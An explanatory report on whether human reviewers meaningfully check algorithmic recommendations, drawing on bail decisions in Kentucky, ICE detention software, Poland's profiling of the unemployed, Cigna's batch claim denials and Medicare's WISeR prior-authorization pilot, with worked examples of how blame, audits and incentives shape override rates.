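Albright isolates the effect in marginal cases by comparing defendants just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk. After the law took effect, those just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail. Part of that gap was due to their milder risk label and lower likelihood of a felony conviction. Those differences also existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points, so subtracting the earlier gap leaves an estimated effect of 6.2 points, or about 40% of the 16% rate just above the line.

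The main difficulty is that the law also made it mandatory to discuss the risk level, which had been optional. Some judges may therefore have become more lenient because they were hearing the risk level for the first time, which would be an effect of information after all.

Albright estimates the size of this problem from the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap in lenient bail at that line was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. Dividing the first by the second suggests that judges were already using the levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% puts the effect of the recommendation between 4.6 and 6.2 points, which is the increase of 30–40% in marginal cases. The 80% is rough because the data include less than three months from before the law and the method assumes that judges had used the levels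 equally often at both lines.

A simpler check is to look at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. A judge hardly needs a label to see that they are low-risk, yet the share given lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Albright's estimate for marginal cases has fallen from 50% in a March 2024 version of the paper. The paper was still at the revision stage with a journal in December 2025, according to Albright's CV (2025).

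### Is it really about blame?

The Kentucky study makes a good case that the recommendation did more than convey information about risk, but it's less convincing about why. Judges may have wanted to respect the legislature's wishes, or a ready-made answer may have saved them some thought during a short phone call. They also had to give a reason for departing from the recommendation, though a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. An Albright abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website says more cautiously that recommendations change "the cost of certain decisions", without specifying that cost.

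Even if blame is the reason, the study can't show how it affected judges. They may have expected less blame for lenient decisions when they followed the law's recommendation, or more blame for demanding money when they went against it. Either would increase lenient bail.

Albright's anecdotes show that some officials use a rule as an excuse, and that some critics blame an official more for departing from one. Judges in New York City often said that they released people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for removal after a defendant with low bail went on to commit a lethal crime, and critics objected partly because the bail didn't fit the risk assessment. The anecdotes don't show how often officials make such excuses or how often critics assign blame this way.

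The judges did not always follow the law's recommendation either. The share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released without having to post money rose 15 points from 31%, so around half still had to post it. American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the overall release rate for these defendants rose even less, from 63% to 67%. Following every recommendation would have raised it by 37 points. The two results are compatible, presumably because some of the people who now left without paying would otherwise have found the money.

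### When immigration officers lost the option

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, studied a change to the software that advises US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers on whether to detain or release someone. Until 5 June 2017, the software could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. After that date, it never recommended release, and releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%.

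According to Hausman, officers overrode release recommendations well over half the time before the change, so any protection from blame those recommendations gave was usually not enough to persuade officers to follow them. But they almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. Once more than nine out of ten recommendations were to detain, an officer who wanted to release someone usually had to override the software, and few did.

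Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who tried to override the system. This gives officers less reason to try, even when they are sure they are right. If a supervisor is going to reverse the override, the officer takes on the trouble and perhaps some blame, and the person stays in detention.

All this fits the idea that officers have something to lose by departing from a recommendation. But ICE changed the software's flight-risk scores at the same time as its recommendations, and Hausman says he couldn't separate the two effects. The software also began to refer two-thirds fewer cases to supervisors, so some people lost a chance of release for reasons unrelated to the officer's fears.

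The change was also a matter of policy, since ICE had decided to detain more people and used the software to do it. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* describes an earlier step in the same direction, when the software stopped recommending release on bond. Unlike judges, ICE officers answer to their supervisors, so they might also have released fewer people if the policy had come in a memo instead.

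*The Human Factor* finds that ICE had updated the software's scoring to accommodate the harsher preferences of its officers and supervisors. This makes the officers' habit of agreeing with detention recommendations harder to interpret, since a low override rate may mean that the software already matched their preferences.

### When agreeing looks bad

So far, the reviewer's reputation has been a reason to agree with the system. It can also be a reason not to.

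For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, to sort blurred photos into 16 categories. They chose a category for each photo, then saw an AI recommendation and could switch to it. A human resources specialist would later score the workers, and 30% of them would get a second job at twice the pay. Some workers knew the specialist would see only how many of their final answers were right. Others knew the specialist would also see how often they had switched.

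When their switching was visible, workers switched in 26.2% of cases instead of 30.5%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They had no good reason to avoid the AI, because they had been told, correctly, that it was right 85% of the time. They also knew that the specialist had been told to judge them only on how accurate they were likely to be in the second job. Telling them that the specialist already knew about their strong track record didn't help.

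Their worry had some basis. When rehired workers rated each other's results, they marked people down slightly more for three extra switches than for one wrong answer, even though they stood to earn more from an accurate partner. The workers seem to have feared looking unsure of themselves. Almog let them choose a quality to highlight in their public feedback, and the share who chose confidence in their own judgment more than doubled when they expected the feedback to mention their use of AI.

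Expecting to be judged can change how people use AI even when their pay isn't at stake. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, gave 220 people online a similar task, followed by a short video call to tell them whether they had won a bonus. Half of them expected the researcher to compare their use of AI with the average during the call. The comparison didn't affect their pay, but this half used the AI 4.5 points less and were 2.7 points less accurate.

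The formula can include this pressure as a cost s that the reviewer pays for agreeing with the system. The threshold for approving against a recommendation to deny becomes

(a + k + e − s) / (a + d + k).

With a = d = 1, k = 2 and e = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8 if s is zero and 0.7 if s is 0.4. If s is greater than 1.2, the threshold falls below 0.5, and the reviewer overturns some denials that she thinks are probably right. An office could cause this by treating a low override rate as a sign of laziness.

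Whether k or s matters more probably depends on what other people can see. Almog's specialist saw each worker's totals but none of the photos, and nobody suffered if a worker mistook a bear for a dog. An official who wrongly approves a request may have to explain that one decision to an angry superior, and can point to the recommendation if they followed it. Judges facing election, for instance, moved towards the algorithm's recommendations to detain.

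A reviewer could also face both pressures at once. She might follow the system in any case that could reach the newspapers, and override it in a few harmless ones so that her record looks independent. That is a guess, but it would be worth checking in an office that publishes override rates, because the average rate would look acceptable even though the riskiest cases got no real review.

None of these studies measured how much the public blames an official. Albright inferred it from changes in judges' decisions, and Almog's evaluators were rating people for a job. A more direct experiment would describe the same harmful decision to different groups, changing only whether the official followed or rejected the software, and ask how much blame the official deserves. It should test wrong approvals and wrong denials separately. If people blame officials for rejecting the software only when a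 wrong approval results, reviewers will have a reason to follow its denials but not its approvals.

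## Does fear of a later audit make staff use their discretion less?

Fear of a later audit probably makes staff less willing to change a system's output openly. They don't necessarily use less discretion overall, because they may still influence the result where the software keeps no record. Between 2014 and 2019, staff in Polish job centres seem to have both avoided open changes and influenced results off the record, although the research on them can't separate the effect of fear from that of lack of time.

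### How an audit changes the reviewer's choice

When a reviewer overrides the system, the software typically stores her name, the time and any reason she gave, but it stores only a standard signature when she agrees.

If an auditor checking decisions months later has time to read only 50 files, the overrides are the obvious place to start. They are few and easy to list, and the auditor can compare the reviewer's answer with the system's and look for flaws in the reviewer's reasons. To find a case where the reviewer wrongly agreed with the system, the auditor has to work through an ordinary file from scratch.

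Suppose the careful reviewer in the invented office overturns 200 of the software's 2,000 denials, 180 of them correctly, and leaves 320 wrong denials in place. A colleague signs all 2,000 denials without reading them. The table shows what an auditor would find, on average, by checking 50 files from each reviewer.

| What the auditor samples | Careful reviewer | Colleague who signs everything |
|---|---|---|
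| Overrides only | 5 wrong overrides | Nothing to sample |
| All 2,000 files, at random | 0.5 wrong overrides and 8 wrong denials left in place | 12.5 wrong denials left in place |

The audit of overrides reveals mistakes only by the careful reviewer, although she made 340 and her colleague made 500. If she learns how the auditor picks files, she can protect herself by overriding less. Under the random audit she has the better record, and she could improve it by catching more of the wrong denials.

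A reviewer who believes that someone may check her overrides will behave much the same whether or not anyone does, so a warning on her screen could be enough to affect her decisions.

### Auditing approvals rewards denial

Auditing overrides pushes reviewers towards the system's answer, whether that is approval or denial. Auditing approvals pushes them towards denial, even when the system recommends approval. An office might audit only approvals for an innocent reason, such as recovering money it paid out by mistake.

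Suppose a reviewer faces a penalty of 1 for either kind of mistake, so she approves whenever a request is more likely valid than not. If an audit of approvals adds an expected penalty of 2 for a wrong approval, she will approve only when she is more than 75% sure the request is valid. An equally strict audit of denials alone would lower that threshold to 25%, and auditing both would return it to 50%. So a strict audit needn't bias her decisions if it is equally strict about both kinds of mistake.

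The two pressures can also combine. Suppose approvals are still audited, and any mistake made against the system's recommendation carries an extra penalty of 2. When the system recommends denial, the reviewer now has to be about 83% sure that the request is valid before she approves it. When it recommends approval, the pressures cancel out and she needs to be only 50% sure. She would therefore be much more reluctant to overturn the system's denials than its approvals.

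### Poland scores its unemployed

In 2014, Poland's labour ministry required job centres to sort every unemployed person into one of three groups, called profiles, using a scoring system. Before that, staff chose whom to help from broad groups named in law, such as the long-term unemployed or single parents. The ministry argued that a standard score would make decisions less subjective.

The system used 24 questions. The software answered eight from registration data, such as age, sex and time out of work, and a staff member called a client counsellor filled in the rest during an interview. Each answer scored between 0 and 8 points, and a higher total supposedly meant the person was less employable. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2020) gives the thresholds and the help attached to each profile. The shares in the last column come from *Poland*,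 an AlgorithmWatch article by the researcher Jędrzej Niklas about the end of the system.

| Profile | Points | Help on offer | Share of unemployed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–22 | Mainly job placement, with more in "justified" cases | 2–5% |
| II | 23–59 | The widest range, including training, apprenticeships and subsidised jobs | About two-thirds |
| III | 60–155 | Outsourced services and two optional programmes, both scarce | Around 30% |

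The people the system rated furthest from a job therefore had access to the least help. GISWatch's *E-government in the welfare state* (2016) reports that 38% of local offices offered no programme for people in profile III. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska estimate that this lack of access may have affected 300,000 to 400,000 people a year.

Unemployed people in Poland get free health insurance, and those in profile III could keep it without having to look for work. So it isn't always obvious which mistakes hurt the applicant. Someone who wanted training lost out by being in profile III, but someone who had registered only for the insurance might have preferred it.

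### A change left a record, and agreement did not

Counsellors could change the profile that the software proposed, which GISWatch describes as a power for exceptional circumstances. They had to type a justification, and the software recorded the change. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018) adds that the software displayed a highlighted warning to remind counsellors that it recorded all changes. The ministry could see the changes and might later check them.

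Agreeing with the result was much safer, because a counsellor who accepted a wrong one was unlikely to hear about it again. Unemployed people had no right of appeal and could ask for a new profile only if their circumstances had changed. Many didn't know what a profile was. One man told the researchers that the interview had caught him by surprise and that he didn't know which profile he had been given.

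An override might not have achieved much either. Moving someone from profile III to profile II allowed them to apply for more programmes but didn't guarantee them a place. Job centres couldn't afford places for everyone who was eligible, and in 2011, before the reform, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people took part in any programme. A counsellor who thought a profile was wrong could reasonably doubt whether changing it was worth the trouble.

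### Where "under 1 in 100" comes from

Niklas writes that, according to early statistics, clerks overrode the result in just under 1 in 100 cases. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska give the ministry's figure as 0.58%. A later paper by Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"), cites ministry data showing that staff accepted 99.4% of results in the first six months. These figures almost certainly come from the same count.

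Much of the later work builds on a 2015 report by Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and a third author. The digital-rights organisation Fundacja Panoptykon (2016) says the report draws on statistics from 100 job centres and interviews with officials and unemployed people. Because the later accounts share authors and data, they shouldn't count as independent confirmations of the override rate or the reasons for it.

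The figure of under 1 in 100 covers the system's first months, when counsellors were unusually rushed because the system had to process everyone who was already unemployed as well as the new arrivals. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues think corrections probably became more common in later years, so the figure may be too low for the system's five years as a whole.

At the launch, about half of counsellors had changed at least one profile, and in 32% of offices nobody had changed any. The average counsellor in 2014 was responsible for 234 unemployed people, so changing 0.58% of profiles would mean changing one or two.

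### Lack of time or fear?

In his article for AlgorithmWatch, Niklas attributes the low rate mainly to lack of time, though he says staff also worried about trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska similarly point to the time needed to write the justification and the chance that the ministry would check it.

Lack of time alone could explain much of the reluctance to override the system. In one short-staffed office, an interview took about seven minutes, and staff saw 60 to 70 people a day. The national average in December 2014 was 5.2 minutes, according to ministry statistics. In 2015, 69% of interviews lasted no more than four minutes, which left about 15 seconds for each question. If a justification took two minutes to write, it would have made a four-minute interview 50% longer. Counsellors under that pressure would rarely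 override the system even if they knew nobody would look at the log.

The accuracy of the scores is a less convincing explanation. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues obtained the scoring rules after Fundacja Panoptykon won a court case against the ministry, and found that the data were unreliable and that the designers had misapplied the statistical model. In an official evaluation that Niklas cites, 44% of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. But a counsellor who thinks a tool is useless in general may still have no particular reason to change the result in front of her.

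The best evidence on what staff did when they disagreed comes from a survey that Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues ran in 2019, with one randomly chosen member of staff in each of 190 offices. When a result seemed wrong to them:

- 18% said they always corrected it
- 40% mostly corrected it
- 9% corrected it about half the time
- 24% mostly left it
- 9% never corrected it

A third of staff usually or always deferred to results they thought were wrong. But a majority said they usually corrected such results, which is hard to reconcile with an override rate of 0.58%.

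As a rough estimate, if "mostly" means correcting three times in four and "mostly left it" means correcting one time in four, staff corrected about 59% of the results they thought were wrong. Given the override rate at the launch, this would mean that counsellors thought only about 1% of results were wrong. Correcting all of them would have raised the override rate to only about 1%.

The calculation is only suggestive, because the survey took place five years after the launch and people may exaggerate how often they go against a computer. If it is roughly right, though, most of the missing overrides were cases where the counsellor never concluded that the result was wrong. Fear could still have contributed, because counsellors who were afraid to change a result had little reason to check it. But with 15 seconds per question, they might not have checked it anyway.

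Some staff gave fear as a reason in the interviews, and the reason made sense in their offices, but the interviews can't show how many overrides fear prevented. Someone who accepted a result without thinking may find it easier to tell a researcher about a strict supervisor than to admit that she wasn't paying attention. Others may have been afraid and not said so. Every counsellor also worked with the same log and the same duty to justify changes, so there was no unmonitored group to compare them with.

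Differences between offices are another reason for caution. Niklas reports that the computer's result settled the decision in many areas, while in others it was only one part of a broader assessment. Some staff adjusted decisions to suit the unemployed person's wishes. All the offices used the same software, so the software alone can't explain these differences. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) attributes the quality of staff oversight in Poland to factors relating to policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Whether a manager is nervous or relaxed could plausibly matter more than an on-screen warning.

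### Discretion moves to the questionnaire

Counsellors could also influence the result without leaving an override in the log, because they decided how to ask the questions and which answers to record.

The ministry advised counsellors not to show the questionnaire to unemployed people, who heard open questions without seeing the possible answers. One question asked whether they expected to find work on their own soon. Answering that they had no chance and that the job centre should find them work scored 7 points, while answering that they had a chance but needed support scored nothing. If someone with 55 points from the other questions says, "I doubt it, I'll need you to find me something," the counsellor could record either answer. The first brings the total to 62 and puts the person in profile III, while the second leaves it at 55, in profile II. In either case she can accept the software's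 result, and the log shows that she agreed with it.

Counsellors had to use some discretion because the 22 permitted answers to a question about obstacles to work did not include homelessness or a criminal record. One told the researchers that she recorded "too much competition" if a homeless person's main problem was the lack of an address, and a lack of job-seeking and self-presentation skills if it was hygiene. Another approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in profile III, whatever the score.

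In other cases, staff seem to have used this freedom to avoid disagreeing openly. In *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) found that counsellors were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it, and sometimes worked around it instead of openly correcting it. Fear of a later check could explain this, since a workaround left no change for anyone to question. Lack of time could explain it equally well, since a workaround also needed no written justification.

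Either way, the override rate understates how much discretion counsellors used. When a counsellor openly overrides a result, an auditor can read the original answers, the software's result and her reasons for changing it. But if she picks answers to get the result she wants, the file looks consistent and the auditor cannot tell what the person said. Monitoring overrides closely could therefore make an office's records less accurate, even though they look more consistent.

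### The Home Office asks for reasons on one side

The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases), which makes recommendations to immigration staff. Staff have to explain in writing why they reject some kinds of recommendation, but not why they accept one. The campaign group Privacy International has complained about the tool. The Home Office replies that it sets no targets for acceptance and encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations.

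The reply addresses officials' fear that managers will disapprove if they reject a recommendation, but not the effort of writing the explanation that a rejection requires. An official who believes her manager welcomes rejections could still accept a doubtful recommendation at the end of a long day because accepting takes one click. The explanation also gives a later auditor something to criticise, as the justifications did in Poland, whatever the Home Office intends.

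However, the rule alone doesn't show that staff accept recommendations they should reject. Asking for reasons may prevent careless rejections, and the explanations could help the Home Office find faults in the tool. An official who is sure that a recommendation is wrong may not hesitate to fill in a form that takes a minute.

Staff have to explain only some rejections, so the Home Office could compare how often they accept recommendations with and without that requirement. A higher acceptance rate with the requirement would be consistent with Privacy International's concern but wouldn't prove it, because the Home Office may require explanations for the recommendations that are most often right. A better test would be to drop the requirement for a random selection of cases, see whether rejections rise, and have someone who hasn't seen the recommendation judge whether the extra rejections were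 correct.

### The case for checking overrides

The overrides an audit prevents would not necessarily have been good ones, since most of the bail judges did worse than their algorithm.

The Polish ministry argued similarly for limiting its counsellors' discretion. Critics said the earlier arrangements left room for arbitrary decisions, produced different policies in different areas and let staff give the best help to the people who needed it least. Profiling didn't remove the obvious cause of the last problem. The reform gave more money to offices with better results, and staff could receive some of it as a bonus, so they still had a reason to choose the most promising candidates for the programmes.

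Overrides could also harm the person being profiled. The ministry's handbook allowed counsellors to change a profile if they sensed a discrepancy between a person's attitude and their answers. According to GISWatch, the guidance instructed staff to treat unemployed people with "limited trust". An override on those grounds might reflect only a counsellor's dislike of someone's manner. Requiring counsellors to write down a reason that their supervisors can read seems a sensible protection, particularly when the person affected can't appeal.

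An audit can also reveal problems that individual reviewers cannot fix. Poland's Supreme Audit Office, which oversees public spending, examined what had happened to people whom the job centres placed in profile III. It concluded that the lack of support had helped keep them unemployed, and it criticised their exclusion from programmes as discriminatory. The government withdrew the system in 2019 for reasons that included these findings and a 2018 Constitutional Court ruling that the law itself should have specified what data the tool could use. The justifications in the override log would not have revealed the problems the auditors found, because counsellors had agreed with most of the profile III placements.

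### How much of the evidence is causal?

Very little of the evidence on automated systems shows whether fear of a later audit makes staff use their discretion less. The Polish studies describe the incentives well and document what staff said and did, but none of them compares similar staff who faced different chances of an audit, which would be needed to measure the effect of fear. The Home Office's rule is also evidence of an incentive, but it doesn't show how staff respond to it.

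A separate literature covers checks on officials who decide without an algorithm. Brodkin and Lipsky wrote in 1983 about quality control in US welfare. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz have studied procurement audits in Chile, and Ho and colleagues have studied quality review at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals. This research can help show how officials respond to being checked, but it can't show whether they use a machine's answer to avoid blame, because the officials studied had no such answer.

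## What happens when clinicians must sign an insurer's denials?

Polish counsellors and Kentucky judges had personal reasons to agree with a recommendation. In US health insurance, the reviewer's employer often has a reason to want agreement too, because it saves or earns money when a denial stands. Reporters, regulators and litigants have documented how quickly some clinicians sign denials and how their employers profit, but they know much less about how many of those denials are wrong.

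### Before, during and after treatment

In prior authorization, an insurer decides before treatment whether the plan will cover it. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) distinguishes this from concurrent review, done while the patient is receiving care, and from claims review, done afterwards to determine who pays.

Insurers use software at all three stages. Some of it follows fixed rules, and some learns from past claims to predict whether the insurer would cover a treatment. KFF cites a survey of 93 insurers in which 84% used AI or machine learning, though that figure includes many uses other than approving and denying care.

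The usual arrangement is like the invented office, where a person signs off only on denials. In Medicare Advantage, for example, a health professional must review any denial based on medical necessity, and insurers can't leave that judgment to software that doesn't account for the patient's circumstances. (Some states have similar rules.) The rules don't specify how long a review should take.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

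PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", is a list of the tests and treatments that the insurer Cigna accepts for particular illnesses. If a billed test doesn't match the diagnosis, software marks the claim for denial and a company doctor signs the denial. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each.

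At about 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in January and February, which would have taken about 40 hours at that speed. Spending five minutes on each file would have taken about 10,000 hours, or roughly five years of full-time work. Even a conscientious doctor could not have properly reviewed that many claims in two months.

Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. The reporting doesn't establish what happened to slow doctors, but opening a file could only worsen a doctor's score. Signing a denial without opening the file isn't automation bias, because the doctor has seen no contrary evidence to discount.

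Cigna wanted such quick signatures because conventional denials were expensive to process. Former executives said that each one involved a nurse and a doctor and could cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna had therefore found it cheaper to pay many small bills than to review them, which unintentionally protected patients with small claims.

PxDx removed most of that expense. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that it would deny more than 17,800 extra claims a year and save about $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial, less than a conventional review would have cost, so the saving depended on doctors not doing one.

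Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and disputed that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that PxDx applies after treatment, so the system denies payment, not care. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the numbers, which come from a spreadsheet column that former Cigna doctors say shows total denials.

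Even if the 1.2-second figure is accurate, it doesn't show that the denials were wrong. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, says it identifies claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. If he is right about nearly all of them, clinicians were signing mostly correct denials as a formality.

A Cigna doctor refused payment for a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland doctor with bone pain. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial on appeal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, although a patient would normally need the test to document one. An outside reviewer reversed the decision seven months after the test. One case can't establish an error rate, but this is the kind of mistake a doctor reading the file should catch.

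Two Cigna members have sued the company in federal court in California. According to The Hospitalist, they allege that Cigna relies on PxDx to avoid the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require. The complaint also cites the 1.2-second figure, which probably isn't independent evidence. KFF wrote in May 2026 that class actions over specific claims algorithms were still in court, so the accusations against Cigna remain allegations.

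KFF also describes a US Labor Department case against a large company that administers employers' health plans. The department alleged that the company automatically denied claims in bulk without judging whether each treatment was medically necessary. The settlement created a fund for patients whose claims the company had improperly denied.

### Staying close to a prediction

Reviewers can be pressured by targets for how long patients receive care, as well as by targets for their own speed. nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. Journalists reported in 2023 that naviHealth had given its staff targets for keeping patients' stays close to the predicted length. UnitedHealth has said that the tool helps plan care and doesn't decide coverage.

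Both accounts could be true. A tool can have no formal power to end anyone's coverage even if managers judge staff by how closely they follow it.

A reviewer has more room for judgment if the company applies its target to the average stay rather than to every patient. Suppose the tool predicts 17 days for each of ten similar patients, and one of them needs 27. If the target applies to every patient, the reviewer misses it by approving the full stay. If it applies to the average, she can approve the extra ten days, but either the average rises by a day or she has to cut a total of ten days from the other nine patients' stays.

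A target like this also makes it hard to check whether the tool is accurate. If staff end coverage on the predicted day, many patients will leave at about that time, and the records will seem to confirm the prediction. To test the tool, the company would need to know how long patients stayed when the prediction didn't influence their coverage, and whether those who left early came to harm.

Howie (2026), in *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program*, mentions two class actions from 2023. One accuses Humana of using proprietary algorithms to illegally deny coverage to Medicare Advantage patients. The other alleges some UnitedHealth patients died before getting a final decision on their appeals of AI-generated denials. These are also allegations, and neither a target nor a death during an appeal shows by itself that the original denial was wrong.

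### Medicare hires six companies

Traditional Medicare, the version that the government runs directly, used to require prior authorization for very little. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a six-year pilot called WISeR, short for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction. It covers 13 kinds of service, including steroid injections for back pain, knee arthroscopy and skin substitutes for wounds. CMS assigned one technology company to each of six states, which Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* lists as follows:

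- Arizona: Zyter
- New Jersey: Genzeon
- Ohio: Innovaccer
- Oklahoma: Humata Health
- Texas: Cohere Health
- Washington: Virtix Health

A Senate record on congress.wiki (2026) describes the procedure. A doctor can ask the vendor for approval before treatment. If the vendor approves, Medicare's payment contractor will generally pay the bill. If the vendor refuses, the contractor will deny the bill, and the usual appeals apply. A doctor can also treat the patient without asking first, but the same vendor then reviews the bill before Medicare pays it, so the patient and doctor risk an unpaid bill.

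Virtix Health says that software can approve a request without a person, but that a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. CMS says that AI does not make the final decision to refuse payment. Howie reports that some Washington doctors doubt whether this review really happens. The state medical association's policy director says they see denials they think no trained physician would make.

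Their suspicion is understandable, but they inferred it from results. A physician who reads a file carefully might still refuse a sensible treatment because Medicare's coverage rules require a document that the clinic didn't send. To tell the two explanations apart, CMS would need to know how long reviewers spend on each file, what they see, and how often they change the software's answer.

### What a denial is worth to the vendor

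CMS pays each vendor a share of the spending it averts. The American Heart Association, which Howie quotes, put the share at 10–20%. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for the programme's records and found two checks on this incentive. Vendors earn nothing from a denial that the patient successfully appeals, and a low score for accuracy and timeliness reduces their pay by 5–10%.

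These checks look weak in a worked example. Suppose a vendor earns $150, or 15% of the price, when its denial of a $1,000 procedure stands, and nothing when it approves the procedure. Patients and doctors in traditional Medicare appealed 6.4% of denied requests in 2022, according to KFF. If they appealed WISeR denials at the same rate and won every time, the vendor would still earn about $140 per denial on average. A 10% cut for poor quality would reduce that to about $126.

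Paying for the clinician's time reduces what the vendor gains from a denial. If a proper review costs the vendor $40, a denial is still worth $86 more than an approval by software. Cutting the review to a quarter of the time saves the vendor another $30. The vendor therefore gains from denying more requests and from reviewing them faster, unless faster reviews lead to more successful appeals or trouble with CMS.

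This arithmetic applies to the company, while a clinician who signs denials on a fixed salary may gain nothing from them. The company can pass its incentive on to her through caseloads, targets, or the way the software presents a request, but the published terms don't show whether any vendor does this to encourage denials. A vendor that denied too much could also lose its contract, which might be worth far more than the extra denials.

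CMS has a reasonable case for rewarding vendors that find waste. Financial Express cites KFF figures showing that Medicare's average spending per skin-substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. Paying vendors a share of averted spending directs their attention to such bills. It also makes wrongful denials of those bills the most profitable, since a 15% share of $21,200 is $3,180. In *Medicare launches pilot program using AI to approve or deny treatment claims*, published in The Independent, health economists conclude that the pilot could save money but needs close monitoring for harm to patients.

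### Where the 47% came from

One contractor in Washington approved only 47% of requests in the pilot through 30 March 2026. The figure comes from a white paper by an advocacy group, the Center for Health & Democracy Education Fund, as summarised by HEALTH CARE un-covered.

The figure likely comes from a status report of the same date among the records EFF obtained. EFF says the report shows that Virtix, the state's only WISeR vendor, denied more requests than it approved in the first three months. So the white paper and EFF almost certainly rely on the same set of government records. The figure is from the start of the pilot and excludes requests still awaiting an answer.

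In Texas, Cohere approved about 62% of requests on first submission, rising to 84% after physician review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. If the rise came entirely from Cohere's own physicians, they approved 22 of every 38 requests that the software hadn't cleared, or about 58%, and were far from signing denials automatically. The figures also fit Cohere's claim, quoted in HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, that its software only automates approvals.

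But the same newsletter describes the 62% as the share approved on the treating doctor's first try. Some of the rise may therefore come from doctors who sent missing documents or argued their case. If so, the rise would show less about how independent Cohere's reviewers are.

| Programme | Requests not approved |
|---|---|
| Washington, January to March 2026 | 53% |
| Texas, early 2026 | 38% at first, 16% after review |
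| Traditional Medicare, 2024 | 22.9% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 7.7% |

The 2024 rate for traditional Medicare is a fairer benchmark for the WISeR pilot than Medicare Advantage. Critics often use Medicare Advantage, which makes the pilot look stricter than it is. Medicare Advantage insurers require authorization for a wide range of care, while traditional Medicare requires it for a few services. Texas ended up below the traditional Medicare rate, and Washington was well above it.

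A refusal rate depends on what doctors request. ACOI's *Call to Action* (2026), which draws on KFF's data, reports that UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of its Medicare Advantage requests, about three times Elevance's 4.2%. But UnitedHealth received 1.0 request per enrollee and Elevance 3.0, so each denied about 13 requests per 100 enrollees.

In Ohio, a high approval rate could also have been misleading. According to EFF, Innovaccer warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software wasn't fully working, and said it would automatically approve every request until it was. The rate would have reflected unfinished software, and clinicians would have had no denials to review.

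### Delays, and care that never happened

CMS expects vendors to answer within 72 hours. Senator Cantwell's office published figures from the University of Washington's hospitals, where approvals that used to take one day for urgent care and three days for standard care were taking 15 to 20 days in April. One request in the records EFF obtained had gone unanswered for 83 days. (CMS notes in its CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that the limit applies to the vendor, and that requests sent through a payment contractor can take longer.)

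A delay can affect patients in much the same way as a denial. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old Oklahoma rancher who drives two and a half hours each way for a quarterly back injection. In February he made the trip, learned that he needed approval first, and had to return about a month later for the injection.

Virtix told Howie that the challenges were normal for a pilot. But CMS required the company to submit a corrective action plan for missing the 72-hour limit, as Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) reports. The order concerned speed, not whether the denials were correct. Virtix could meet the limit by hiring clinicians, which should benefit patients, or by giving each clinician less time per file, which would produce faster answers but might make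 the review worse.

CMS defends the WISeR pilot by saying that it leaves Medicare's coverage rules unchanged and excludes emergencies, inpatient-only services and treatments where delay could put patients at substantial risk. The agency also argues that closer review can spare patients treatments that won't help them.

The pilot has probably reduced treatment. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett, published in October, that compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. Spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the earlier level, and the other targeted services by 19.5%. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* adds that services outside the pilot showed no significant change, which makes an unrelated cause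 less likely.

These results stop at the end of June, and Neprash says they can't show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The drop in care could include patients whom a vendor refused, patients whose doctors stopped asking, and patients still waiting. Vendors' approval rates cover only the patients who were refused, not the other two groups.

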